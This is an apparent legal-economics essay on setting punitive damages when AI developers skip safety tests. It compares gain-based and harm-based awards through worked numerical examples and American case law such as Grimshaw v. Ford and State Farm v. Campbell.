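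Even if the allegation is true, the gain is only the difference between OpenAI's value and what it would have been worth had it launched GPT-4o a few months later. The full $214 billion increase would be the gain only if the later launch would have left the company's value at $86 billion, but investors were also paying for its other models, its hundreds of millions of users and the products they expected it to build. If the later launch would have reduced a $300 billion value by 1 percent, the gain was $3 billion, still far more than the cost of the tests. But nobody can observe a 1 percent difference directly, because the value of a fast-growing company can change by more than that in a week for unrelated reasons.

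A developer's valuation is mostly a forecast of its future profits, so a court that took both the extra revenue from the early release and the resulting rise in valuation would charge the developer twice for much of the same money. EPA tries to avoid double counting by listing all the expected payments in each scenario before comparing them, and a court could do the same.

Sometimes a higher valuation does bring a separate benefit. Suppose a developer launches early to impress investors just before raising $10 billion. Without the launch, investors would have valued the existing company at $100 billion and received 9.1 percent of the shares. With it, they value the company at $105 billion and receive 8.7 percent. If the launch did nothing for the company's long-term prospects, existing shareholders keep about $435 million in shares that they would otherwise have given up. Most of the gain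 would then come from the timing of the launch, and a court could look for evidence of this in what the company told investors.

*Musk v. OpenAI* produced even larger estimates, although the case concerns OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit structure, not safety testing. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In January 2026 his expert estimated that the company had made between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion in "wrongful gains" from his contributions, and that Microsoft, its largest investor, had made between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion.

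Those figures depend on how much of OpenAI's present value the expert attributes to Musk's money and help. The expert's lower total, about $79 billion, is roughly 2,000 times what Musk gave. A claimant who used the same approach in a safety case would have to say what share of a company's value came from skipping a month of tests. Comparing the early release with a later one is more modest and leaves experts less room to disagree by tens of billions of dollars.

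### Expected and actual gains

The developer's actual gain may differ greatly from what it expected. It might rush out a model that is worse than a rival's, gain no customers, and save only the $12 million cost of the tests. The Science Advisory Board discusses a similar case, in which a company illegally builds on a wetland and the new business fails. A penalty based on actual profit would be zero, even though the company broke the law because it expected to make money.

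The board's members could not agree on a general rule. Most could think of cases where the expected gain would be fairer or would deter better, but they worried about how to prove that gain. They suggested looking at the business plan the company's executives and directors had approved. Where the violation reduced the company's own risk, they thought the insurance premiums the company had avoided might be a measure of that benefit.

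For deterrence, the expected gain is the better measure, because a developer has only its expectations when it decides whether to run the tests. The length of the delay should also be an expected value. Suppose the tests take four weeks and have a one in ten chance of finding a flaw that takes another ten weeks to fix. The developer's expected delay from testing is then five weeks. After an incident has revealed the flaw, a court might assume that careful testing would have delayed the release by 14 weeks. Basing the gain on 14 weeks would treat the developer as if it had known about the flaw, and dividing the result by q would make the error much larger.

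An incident can also cost the developer money, for instance if customers leave or it has to withdraw the model. Suppose these losses come to $60 million. The court should divide the developer's $100 million gain from skipping the tests by a q of 10 percent and then subtract the $60 million, which leaves a total award of $940 million. It should subtract the $60 million last because the developer loses that money only if there is an incident, while it keeps the $100 million either way. The developer may argue that it gained only $40 million and should therefore pay $400 million. With that award, it would expect to lose $46 million by skipping the tests, including its own losses from the incident, and would still come out $54 million ahead.

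## What deterrence is lost when the gain is small and the risk is large

Courts will rarely measure a developer's gain exactly. An overestimate gives the developer an extra reason to run the tests, but an underestimate lets it skip them, pay the award and keep the rest of the gain, however dangerous the omission was.

Polinsky and Shavell consider the main flaw in gain-based liability to be that if a court even slightly underestimates the gain, the act stays profitable however much harm it does. In their example, an act is worth $1,000 to someone and the court measures the gain as $950. After paying $950, he still makes $50, whether the act does $2,000, $20,000 or $200,000 of harm. If he had to pay for the harm instead, a court could value a $20,000 harm at only $2,000 and he would still lose money.

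### How much a one-dollar error costs

Polinsky and Shavell built a model to compare liability based on gain with liability based on harm when courts make mistakes. Each person can commit an act that is certain to benefit him and harm someone else, and he does so if he expects to come out ahead. The court estimates the gain and the harm, and finds him negligent if its estimate of the gain is lower. A person found negligent pays either the estimated gain or the estimated harm, depending on the rule. The court's errors are random, unrelated to each other and zero on average. In the version they simulated, each person knows in advance what errors the court will make in his case.

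The simulation has a million people, whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100, with every combination equally common. If the court made no errors, people would commit only the acts whose gain to them exceeded the harm to others, and total gains would exceed total harms by $16.665 million. The table shows how much errors reduce that figure.

| Largest error in the gain | Largest error in the harm | Net benefit under gain-based liability | Net benefit under harm-based liability |
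|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $11.270 million (32% lower) | $16.658 million (less than 1% lower) |
| $1 | $25 | $10.795 million (35% lower) | $15.948 million (4% lower) |

If the court's error is limited to $1, its estimate of the gain is a dollar too low, exactly right or a dollar too high, each about equally often. Nearly a third of the people whom the court ought to deter can therefore pay the award and keep a dollar. They all go ahead, including some who do $100 of harm for a gain of $2.

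Slightly more accurate courts would not solve the problem. If a court's errors were still at most $1 but could be any number of cents, it would underestimate the gain nearly half the time instead of a third of the time. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the loss from gain-based liability need not shrink towards zero as errors about the gain get smaller. Small errors about the harm do less damage because they change someone's decision only when the harm is close to the gain. Someone who makes $60 by causing $61 of harm may go ahead because of a court's mistake, but society loses only $1.

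The 32 percent loss depends heavily on people knowing the court's errors in advance. Suppose they knew only that the court might be off by a dollar in either direction. Someone considering a very harmful act would then expect to pay an amount equal to his gain, and Polinsky and Shavell assume that a person who only breaks even does not act. Gain-based liability would still do worse, but only for acts whose harm is close enough to the gain that the court might not find negligence.

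An AI developer could probably predict that a cautious court would tend to underestimate its gain, because the money saved by skipping tests is the easiest part to prove and the revenue from an earlier release is the hardest. Boeing's 2021 penalty equalled what it had saved on simulator training and apparently left out any sales it would otherwise have lost. A developer could use its own forecasts to estimate roughly how much a court is likely to miss.

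### When experts disagree by a factor of a hundred

The simulation's errors about harm are at most $25, when the average harm is about $50, whereas two AI experts' estimates of harm might differ by a factor of a hundred. When people know the court's errors in advance, Polinsky and Shavell's proof that harm-based liability is better than gain-based liability covers only small enough errors. When people know only how the errors are distributed, harm-based liability is better however large the errors are, as long as they average out to zero.

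When a court finds negligence, a harm-based award exceeds a gain-based one even if the court has underestimated the harm. This is because a court finds negligence only if it estimates the harm to be greater than the gain. In the running example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping tests that would have prevented about $1 billion of expected harm. If a jury thinks the tests would have prevented less than $100 million of harm, it finds no breach, and the developer owes nothing under either measure. If it puts the figure just above $100 million, a harm-based award still slightly exceeds the gain.

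Overestimating the harm can favour the gain-based award if developers can predict the mistake. A court that overestimates the harm may find a breach where the tests were not worth running. A harm-based award would make developers run them anyway, while a gain-based award that is slightly too small would let them skip the tests, which is the right decision here. Cooter and Porat accept that the smaller size of their award can reduce or increase the effect of errors on how much care people take.

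Skipping a useful test can cost society far more than running a worthless one. Suppose ten developers each decide whether to run $100 million of tests, and courts would find a breach by any developer that skipped them. The tests are worthless for nine of the developers, but for the tenth they would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. If harm-based awards make all ten run the tests, the nine waste $900 million in total. If gain-based awards are slightly too low and all ten skip the tests, society loses $900 million on the tenth, which is the $1 billion of harm minus the $100 million saved on its tests. The two losses are equal in this example, so harm-based awards do better if fewer than nine in ten findings of breach are wrong.

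Very large errors also undermine the assumption that mistakes average out. Suppose N, the expected uncollectable harm, is $1 billion, as in the running example. If half of juries overestimate it by a factor of 100, at $100 billion, and half underestimate it by the same factor, at $10 million, their average estimate is about $50 billion, or 50 times too high.

The low juries would find no breach, since the tests cost $100 million. If the court ignored this and set q, the probability of liability, at 10 percent, the gain-based award would stay at $1 billion, but the developer would pay it half as often as the court assumed. It would expect to pay $50 million, which is less than the tests cost, so it would skip them. The high juries would make a harm-based award of about $1 trillion. Even if the developer could pay only $20 billion, it would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would run the tests.

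Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion therefore seems to hold despite errors of this size, although it is strange to rely on an average award that is 50 times too large. A court could correct the gain-based award by setting q at 5 percent, to allow for juries that wrongly clear the developer, but it would have to know how often juries do that.

### The margin for error in the running example

The gain in the running example included $12 million for the tests, and the rest came from releasing the model early. If the court counted only the $12 million, it would divide that by a q of 10 percent and set the total award at $120 million. The developer would expect to pay $12 million and come out $88 million ahead. If the court missed only the $18 million of later profit from customers won by launching first, the developer would still expect to come out $18 million ahead. The harm-based total, $10.05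 billion including compensation, would be the same in either case because the court does not use the gain to calculate it.

The developer's own estimate of q matters as much as the court's. If the developer thinks its chance of paying is 5 percent rather than 10, the gain-based award fails to deter it, just as it does when a jury sets q too high. The harm-based award still deters the developer unless it thinks that chance is below about 1 percent.

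Developers may well be too optimistic. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in frontier AI, which he describes as a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. He also thinks market forces discipline firms much less over catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than their customers than over small risks or product faults. This is a problem for a gain-based award because it relies on other costs, such as lost business, to leave the developer with a loss rather than breaking even, and those costs may be smallest where the risk is greatest.

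In *Efficient liability law when parties*, Franzoni asks which liability rule works best when the injurer and the victim disagree about the probability of harm. The level of care depends on the injurer's beliefs under strict liability and on the victim's under negligence. If the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, Franzoni finds that the best rule is strict liability with damages larger than the loss. An AI developer that is less worried than the public about its models would be such an injurer. The result supports a larger award, but it also favours strict liability, under which an award measured only by gain works badly.

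### A $2 million saving

The margin is smallest relative to the harm when the gain is small. Suppose the developer skips a $2 million test that would not have delayed the release. As before, skipping it adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is still $1 billion. It also has the same 10 percent chance of leading to an incident for which the developer must pay $50 million in compensation.

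The gain-based total is $2 million divided by 10 percent, or $20 million. This is less than the compensation, so punitive damages are zero. A company that created $1 billion of expected harm to save $2 million would owe no more than it would for an ordinary accident.

On these figures, compensation is enough. The developer expects to pay $5 million, more than it saves by skipping the test, so it should run the test. But it would skip the test if it thought the chance of paying was below 4 percent. Under the harm-based award, it would do so only if it thought the chance was below 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. The table gives these break-even points for several gains, holding the true q at 10 percent, compensation at $50 million and N at $1 billion.

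| Gain from skipping the test | Total payment under the gain-based measure | Gain-based measure deters if the developer's estimate of q is above | Harm-based award deters if the developer's estimate of q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | 10% | 1% |
| $20 million | $200 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| $5 million | $50 million (no punitive part) | 10% | 0.05% |
| $2 million | $50 million (no punitive part) | 4% | 0.02% |

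As the gain falls, a harm-based award leaves more room for error, while a gain-based award leaves none until the gain is so small that compensation exceeds the award. A court could add a margin to the gain, as Polinsky and Shavell suggest, but a percentage of the $2 million gain would be tiny compared with the risk. Adding 50 percent would bring the total to $30 million, still less than the compensation.

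The person who decides may also gain much more than the company saves. A manager whose bonus depends on launching by the end of the quarter may skip a $2 million test that the company would have wanted to run. Trout includes managerial incentives and short-term profits among the distortions that can lead firms to take too little care. Neither kind of award directly affects the manager, but a larger one gives the company a stronger reason to supervise him.

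### Equal awards for unequal risks

Two omissions that save the same amount lead to the same gain-based award, even if one is far more dangerous. Suppose a developer plans two tests that cost $20 million each. The first checks whether a model leaks customers' data and would prevent $50 million of expected harm. The second checks whether the model would help someone make a dangerous virus and would prevent $5 billion. If q is 10 percent for both, skipping either test leads to a total award of $200 million. Harm-based awards would start from about $500 million and $50 billion, respectively.

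The difference matters when the developer is going to skip one of the tests. If every award worked perfectly, it would run both. A company with enough staff for only one test before launch has no financial reason under the gain-based award to choose the virus test. It might well choose the data test, because customers ask about data leaks. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the idea that penalties should rise with the harm, so that people who break the rules anyway do so in the less harmful way.

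The evidence also depends on which test the developer skips. Leaked data produces angry customers and lawsuits, so q may be higher for the data test than for the virus test. If q is 50 percent for the data test and 1 percent for the virus test, the gain-based totals are $40 million and $2 billion. Skipping the virus test, the more dangerous omission, leads to the larger award, but only because victims are less likely to win compensation for it. The developer expects to pay $20 million in either case.

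### Mistakes that save nothing

A careless mistake can create as much risk as a deliberate shortcut, even though it saves the company no money. *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* (Cooter and Porat, 2014) gives the example of a motorist driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles without cruise control. The limit is 70 miles per hour and he aims for 65, but his speed varies, and he has an accident at 73 that he would have avoided at 70. He did not choose to speed, and he gained perhaps a few seconds.

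They distinguish first-order precautions, such as keeping to a safe speed, from second-order precautions, such as checking the speedometer or resting, which make a lapse less likely. A driver can choose to take second-order precautions but only partly controls whether he keeps to a safe speed. Courts generally hold him liable for a lapse even if he did everything reasonable to avoid it.

An engineer at an AI company might enter the wrong setting for the closed environment in which the company tests a model, giving the model access to the internet. Entering the right setting would have cost no more, so the company gains nothing from the mistake. The gain-based punitive award is therefore zero, and the company owes only compensation. A forgotten test does produce a gain, because the company saves the cost of running it, although nobody skipped it for that reason.

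The company could reduce such mistakes by paying a second engineer $200,000 to check the settings before each release. Suppose the check would cut the chance of a mistake from one percent to half a percent. Suppose also that a mistake creates the same risks as the skipped tests in the running example. With compensation alone, the company expects to pay $50,000 per release for these mistakes without the check, so the check would save it only $25,000. With the harm-based award, the check would save it about $5 million, and the company would pay the engineer.

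A gain-based award could achieve the same result if the court treated the missing check, rather than the wrong setting, as the breach. Dividing the $200,000 saving by the one-in-2,000 chance that omitting the check leads to a payment gives a total of $400 million. But a claimant who can prove negligence from the wrong setting has little reason to investigate how the company organised its checks. Cooter and Porat also point out that courts usually cannot observe second-order precaution unless the injurer reveals it. The court would then have to estimate a probability as small as one in 2,000, and an error in that estimate could change the award greatly.

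Large awards for lapses have their own drawbacks. Cooter and Porat argue that liability for unavoidable lapses distorts the care people take and discourages activities that benefit others, such as practising medicine. They therefore think people who take reasonable second-order precautions should sometimes have a defence. The defence would also give people a reason to record their precautions, which an AI company could easily do by logging who checked which setting. Existing law would rarely allow punitive damages for a mere lapse anyway.

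Courts may also find it harder to punish the deliberate omissions that gain-based awards are designed for. Cooter and Porat describe *Powell v. Kleinman*, a California case in which a patient sued his doctors for failing to diagnose a spinal injury promptly. The court rejected the claim that they should have tested for weakness at the outset, which was a question of judgment. It allowed claims that they failed to carry out a scan they had decided on, and that they assumed without checking that the hospital had done other tests. If courts treated AI developers this way, a developer that considered a safety test and decided against it would be harder to sue than one that forgot to run it, although only the first acted for gain.

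### Safety work that no court has asked for

A gain-based award gives a developer no reason to take a precaution that a court would not have required. Suppose its researchers secretly invent a method that costs $5 million and would reduce the expected harm from a model by $500 million. No claimant would complain that the company failed to use it, so the company would have nothing to disgorge. Harm-based damages under negligence have mostly the same gap. But harm-based damages can also be awarded under strict liability, where using the method would reduce the company's expected damages by up to $500 million.

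Trout finds that developers already do too little safety research, since they pay the costs up front while much of the benefit goes to others. Liability for omitted precautions could make this worse, because if a company publishes a new test and later releases a model without running it, claimants can cite the test as an omitted precaution.

A developer could also reduce risk by releasing fewer models, but a gain-based award gives it little reason to. Cooter and Porat find that because their award is smaller than compensation, injurers typically do more of the risky activity, while victims do less because they expect to recover less than they lose.

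This finding applies to an award that replaces compensation. If the developer pays compensation first and any gain-based punitive damages on top, victims recover at least their losses and have no such reason to withdraw. Withdrawing would also do little against a catastrophe, because a business can stop using a chatbot it distrusts but people cannot avoid a pandemic that way. The effect on developers remains, because they still pay much less than they would under a harm-based award.

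The size of the award affects even a careful developer if a lapse or a court's mistake could still make it pay. Suppose each release carries a 1 percent chance of having to pay the award from the running example. The expected payment per release is then $10 million under the gain-based measure and about $100 million under the harm-based one. If a minor new version of its model would bring in $60 million of profit, the developer would release it under the first measure but not the second.

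Which outcome is better depends on the risk that remains after careful testing. Suppose users would gain another $30 million from the new version, making it worth $90 million before counting the risk. If the remaining expected harm is $200 million, society is better off without the release, and the harm-based award has prevented it. If the remaining expected harm is $20 million, the same award has kept a useful product off the market. The award depends on how dangerous it was to omit the precaution that the court believes the developer skipped, which may have little to do with the danger that remains after testing. A charge on each release based on its remaining risk would be more precise, but it would require the estimate of N that gain-based awards avoid.

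Cooter and Porat count higher activity as an advantage when it benefits people who do not pay for it, as frontier AI does to some extent. They also argue that smaller awards reduce the excessive caution caused by uncertainty about what courts will do.

### What a small award has in its favour

Small gains are easier to offset than large ones. If a developer saved $2 million by skipping a test, a 10 percent chance of $20 million in legal fees, lost customers and wasted management time would cancel the saving on average. If it gained $100 million, those costs would have to reach $1 billion at the same probability. So when a gain-based award provides no punitive damages, other costs are often most likely to be enough to deter the developer. This argument is weakest where the developer thinks it will almost certainly never face a claim, since those costs also depend on somebody discovering the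 problem.

Smaller awards also cost less to impose and give a company less reason to hide evidence. If the developer in the running example could cut its chance of paying from 10 percent to 5 percent by keeping poor records or discouraging staff from reporting problems, it would save about $500 million in expected payments under the harm-based award and only $50 million under the gain-based one.

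A harm-based award could even give potential claimants a reason to provoke an incident, because the victims in the running example lost $50 million and would share $10.05 billion. Polinsky and Shavell note that lower awards under negligence encourage victims to take more care, but think this effect has limited importance because the law restricts recovery by people who did not make reasonable efforts to avoid harm. They also suggest that harm-based liability has an advantage when victims are more risk-averse than injurers, because it tries to compensate victims fully. That advantage largely disappears here because the victims of the near miss receive full compensation under either measure, and the extra money under the harm-based award does not go to the much larger group the catastrophe threatened.

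Another reply is that a harm-based award may be too large for the developer to pay. In a commentary for LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, Weil counts an incident as a near miss only if its harm would not bankrupt whoever is liable. But a company that can easily pay for the injury may still be unable to pay the punitive award. If N were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the harm-based award in the running example would be about $1 trillion.

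Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* discusses two kinds of injurer who expect to pay less than the full cost of what they do: those who would be insolvent and those whom victims may never catch. Both may take less care as a result. Dividing an award by q corrects for the chance of escaping liability, but the award grows as q falls, which makes insolvency more likely. Both measures have this problem, but when the risk is large, the harm-based award exceeds what the developer can pay at a much higher q. If a developer could pay at most $10 billion, a harm-based award with N at $1 billion would exceed that limit at any q below about 10 percent. The gain-based award would exceed it only at a q below 1 percent for the $100 million gain, and below 0.02 percent for the $2 million gain.

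Even so, the gain-based award does not deter better. Suppose again that the developer can pay $10 billion and that q is 10 percent. The most it can expect to lose is $1 billion, which is still ten times what it gained by skipping the tests. A harm-based award that takes everything the developer has still deters at least as strongly as a smaller one. But insolvency removes the distinction between large risks and enormous ones. The developer expects to lose about $1 billion whether N is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so within that range it has no more reason to avoid a larger risk than a smaller one. A harm-based award therefore also leads to equal payments for unequal risks when the risks are greatest.

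An award that takes everything may also close a company whose products millions of people use. A company that already expects one ruinous judgment has little left to lose from the next omission, so it loses its incentive to take care at a time when it may be cutting costs to survive. If a court can take the gain without bankrupting the company, the threat of losing money still affects its later decisions. The choice of measure may hardly matter for a small developer. If it gained $100 million and has only $1 billion to lose, awards under both measures would take the full $1 billion.

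## How courts have used the defendant's profit to set punitive damages

For decades, American judges reviewing punitive damages have considered the defendant's profit, usually as one factor among several. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this practice in *Pacific Mutual v. Haslip* (1991). An insurance agent in Alabama had kept some of the premiums on policies he sold to a city's employees, leaving the employees without cover. A jury awarded punitive damages against his company, Pacific Mutual, which argued that the award violated due process, the constitutional protection against unfair or arbitrary treatment by the state.

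The Court upheld the award, partly because Alabama's judges reviewed punitive damages against a list of seven factors. One was how profitable the wrong had been, and whether it was desirable to remove that profit and have the defendant "also sustain a loss". Other factors included the harm likely to result from the conduct, the defendant's finances, and any other awards against it for the same conduct, which weighed towards a smaller award. The Court held that this list restrained juries enough to satisfy the Constitution, but did not require other states to adopt it.

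Alabama's list fits the advice to set an award slightly above the gain, but it does not account for the chance that the defendant would have escaped liability. In the running example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping tests and owes $50 million in compensation, so punitive damages of $50 million would remove the rest of its profit. The gain-based formula sets punitive damages at $950 million because it divides the gain by q, the 10 percent probability of liability, before subtracting compensation. The other $900 million therefore depends on whether a court may divide by q.

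### What Ford saved on the Pinto

The best-known American case about a manufacturer's savings on safety is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and a larger Ford hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The impact punctured the Pinto's fuel tank, and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

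Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank could leak after an impact at 21 miles per hour. The court listed fixes that would have cost between $1.80 and $9.95 per car. For $15.30, Ford could have combined several of them and made the tank safe in a collision with a car of the same size at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save the money.

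The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, and his compensation came to about $2.5 million after deductions for earlier settlements. His lawyers had asked for $100 million in punitive damages, according to *Beyond the Multiple Punishment Problem* (Colby, 2003). This was their estimate of what Ford had saved by keeping the design on Pintos and other small cars until federal standards forced a change on its 1977 models.

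The trial judge suggested another possible source for the jury's figure, an internal report in which Ford's engineers estimated that the company could save $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protective linings to its fuel tanks. But Ford expected that saving in 1974 and 1975, across most of its range, and it had built the Grays' Pinto in October 1971. The $10.9 million was good evidence of how Ford made decisions, but it was not what Ford gained from the decision that injured Grimshaw.

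In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co., the judge ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million in punitive damages, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that figure. The court called an exact formula for punitive damages "manifestly impossible as well as undesirable". It reasoned that a manufacturer may profit more by treating compensation as a cost of doing business than by fixing a defect, and that an award the company can write off will not deter it. The court said an award would deter if it affected the company's prices and so its competitive position.

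The $3.5 million award probably did not do so, since Ford was worth $7.7 billion. The award was about 0.045 percent of that, although the opinion gives a figure roughly ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A gain-based calculation would have started from the $15.30 Ford saved on each car by leaving out the fixes, which would come to $15.3 million for a million cars. Ford paid about $6.6 million to Grimshaw and the Gray family together, so it would have needed to lose three such cases before the omission cost it money.

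### What the company has to have known

In California, a large gain doesn't justify punitive damages unless the claimant also proves oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, Ford argued that this definition could cover almost any design decision, because a safer design is nearly always possible. The court agreed that the test should be whether Ford had disregarded the probability of injury, not just the possibility. But it upheld the verdict because Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injuries were virtually certain.

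This distinction could create a problem for a claimant suing an AI developer. Any one Pinto was unlikely to burn, but Ford sold so many that some of its customers were almost sure to be hurt. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may likewise be almost sure to cause some ordinary injuries. A catastrophe with a one-in-10,000 chance is harder to call probable. Yet in the running example, the claimant would have to rely on the catastrophe to prove that the tests were worth running, and on the smaller incident, which had a 10 percent chance, to prove malice. A court might hold that consciously ignoring even a small chance of an enormous disaster is malice, but *Grimshaw* does not go that far.

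In 1987 the California legislature made malice harder to prove by requiring that the conduct be "despicable" and that the claimant prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case.

States differ about who in a company has to be at fault for it to owe punitive damages. In California, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the wrong, approved it, or known that the employee responsible was unfit. The court in *Grimshaw* looked at how much power people had over company policy, not at their titles, and found it enough that two of Ford's vice presidents knew of the test results. Alabama makes a company pay punitive damages for an employee's fraud even if nobody senior was involved. The U.S. Supreme Court found this reasonable in *Haslip*, because a company that paid only for its own fault would have a reason to supervise its agents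 less.

The choice between these rules matters most for misconduct below the top of an AI company. If managers decide to release a model without running its tests, the claimant can probably satisfy either rule. If a team leader falsifies a test report to meet a deadline, the company might owe punitive damages in Alabama, but not in California unless someone senior knew.

California law also barred heirs from recovering punitive damages for a death, although the victim's estate could recover them if the victim had survived even briefly or if the accident had damaged the victim's property first. Gray lived for three days, but her family received no punitive damages because they had sued as heirs. The court admitted that it was difficult to explain why a wrongdoer should escape punishment by killing somebody instantly. Under this rule, an AI incident that killed its victims at once might lead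 to no punitive damages.

### One claimant and a thousand other sales

Lawyers often ask juries to take the profit from every sale of a dangerous product, even when they represent only one victim. Colby quotes a lawyer in an Indiana case about the Ford Bronco II who multiplied a saving of $83 per vehicle by the number sold and asked for $58.1 million. Courts in Oklahoma and Idaho had endorsed such awards.

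In *Johnson v. Ford Motor Co* (2005), the Supreme Court of California considered whether a claimant could use the defendant's profit to justify a punitive award. In 1998 Greg and Jo Ann Johnson bought a used Ford Taurus for $17,411. The previous drivers had taken it in for transmission trouble at least four times and asked Ford to buy it back. California's "lemon law" required Ford to do so and to warn the next buyer. Ford instead gave the drivers a $1,500 credit towards a new vehicle, and the dealer sold the Taurus to the Johnsons without telling them its history.

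The jury awarded the Johnsons $17,811.60 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Their lawyer had argued that Ford saved $6,000 to $10,000 with each credit and issued about 1,000 credits a year in California, for a total of $6 million to $10 million a year. He asked the jury to award at least that much in punitive damages.

All seven justices agreed that the Johnsons could not justify $10 million in this way. They had proved only that Ford defrauded them. Ford gave credits to customers for various reasons, sometimes when the car had no defect, and the lawyer had used the savings for 2000 and 2001 although the Johnsons bought their car in 1998. The court also worried that when other buyers sued, another jury might take the same profits again, or refuse to and leave later victims with nothing. And if one claimant could take all the profits, Ford could lose the benefit of a hundred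 successful defenses by losing one case.

The Supreme Court of California did not object to taking the profit Ford made from the claimants themselves, and called this a logical step toward deterrence. On the evidence at trial, buying back a lemon cost Ford $8,500 to $13,500, so giving a $1,500 credit instead saved it $7,000 to $12,000 on the Johnsons' car. Because this saving is less than the Johnsons' compensation, the gain-based measure would give no punitive damages unless the court divided the saving by q.

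But the justices thought a lower court might have cut the award too far, to $53,435, or three times the compensation. That court had apparently believed it could not consider how much Ford made from treating other customers the same way. A majority held that it could, because repeated and profitable wrongdoing is more reprehensible than an isolated act. California's statute mentions evidence of the defendant's profits from the wrongful course of conduct. The majority also cited a 1996 model act under which courts would consider any gain beyond what the defendant was likely to lose in lawsuits for compensation or restitution. That measure is the gain minus compensation, again without any adjustment for q.

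The court left open whether a defendant's total profits could ever justify an award. An AI case might test this better than the Johnsons' did. If a developer skipped one set of tests before a release, the same omission would have injured the claimant and produced the $100 million, so the claimant would not have to prove a thousand other frauds.

Repeated awards would still be a concern, because everyone the model injured could seek punitive damages based on the same gain. In *Grimshaw*, the court answered that Ford could raise this problem in the next case, and that the first claimant could fairly receive more because that claimant bears the cost of uncovering the misconduct. That cost would be high against an AI developer that holds most of the evidence in its own files. It would still be safer for one court to hear all the claims together and take the gain only once.

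### The Supreme Court's limits

The main constitutional limits come from three decisions. The first, *BMW v. Gore* (1996), concerned BMW's policy of not telling buyers about minor damage repaired before sale. As the Supreme Court of California recounts, an Alabama buyer whose new car BMW had repainted proved a loss of $4,000. The jury heard that BMW had sold about 1,000 such cars nationwide, and awarded $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court halved the award, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the remaining $2 million.

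Under *Gore*, courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the claimant's actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct. The comparison with civil penalties would hurt a claimant who relied on SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The *Grimshaw* court instead treated weak penalties as a reason for larger punitive awards. The maximum federal fine for a related series of car safety violations was $800,000. A claimant could reply that the comparison with civil penalties is less useful for a negligence claim, which does not rest on a statute.

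Under *Gore*, a state also may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful in other states. AI developers sell their models everywhere, so most of the gain from an early release would come from outside any one state. If only a tenth of the $100 million came from customers in the state where the claimant sued, the developer could argue that the total award should also be cut to a tenth, from $1 billion to $100 million. The claimant could answer that the wrong was a single decision to skip the tests, however widely the developer sold the model. *Gore* does not settle this dispute, because BMW's gain came from separate sales in different states.

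In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against its customers. The jury awarded them $145 million in punitive damages after hearing about the company's practices across the country, many of them unrelated to the case. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the award, which was 145 times the compensation, and said it preferred single-digit multiples. According to *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a chapter on the case, the Court also referred to its earlier statement that an award of more than four times compensation might be close to the constitutional limit. It suggested that when compensation is already substantial, the limit might be a punitive award equal to the compensation.

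In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to people outside the lawsuit when it decides how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but may not use punitive damages to punish the defendant directly for that harm. The widow of Jesse Williams, an Oregon smoker, had sued for deceit. She was awarded about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, almost 100 times as much, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*. Fortune's *Punitive damages ruling narrow confusing victory for business* (2007) found the Court's distinction confusing and noted that even Philip Morris had accepted that harm to others was relevant to reprehensibility.

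The Court sent the case back without deciding whether $79.5 million was too much. Oregon's highest court then let the award stand because it found the jury instruction Philip Morris had proposed defective under state law, and in 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal. The punitive award that survived was nearly 100 times compensation, a ratio the Supreme Court never approved.

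### Whether dividing by q punishes harm to others

Dividing by q, the chance that the company has to pay, can produce the same award that the California justices rejected. Suppose Ford saved $10,000 on each of 1,000 cars and only one buyer sued and won. Taking all of Ford's savings gives $10 million, and so does dividing the $10,000 saved on one car by the one-in-1,000 chance of paying. When a company has wronged many people in the same way, a court that forbids the first calculation will probably distrust the second.

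The objection is weaker when there was only one omission. In the running example, q could be as low as 10 percent partly because half of such omissions injure nobody. Correcting for that alone gives a total of $200 million, of which $150 million is punitive. It is hard to see how this could punish the developer for harming strangers, since no stranger is harmed in those cases.

The rest of the correction multiplies the total by five to allow for victims who never find out what injured them or who lose in court. This looks more like charging the developer for people outside the case. The claimants could answer that a single incident has no other victims, and that the cases that fail are only ways their own lawsuit could have gone wrong. They could also point out that *Williams* concerned harm to other people, whereas the award measures the developer's gain. These arguments are reasonable,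 but a trial judge who accepted them would be extending the law.

Harm-based awards face a more serious problem, because Weil's formula charges the developer for expected uncollectable harm, nearly all of which would fall on people outside the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court allows a jury to treat a substantial risk to the public as evidence of reprehensibility, but not to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. It therefore seems unlikely that a jury may punish a company directly for risking an injury to them that never happened.

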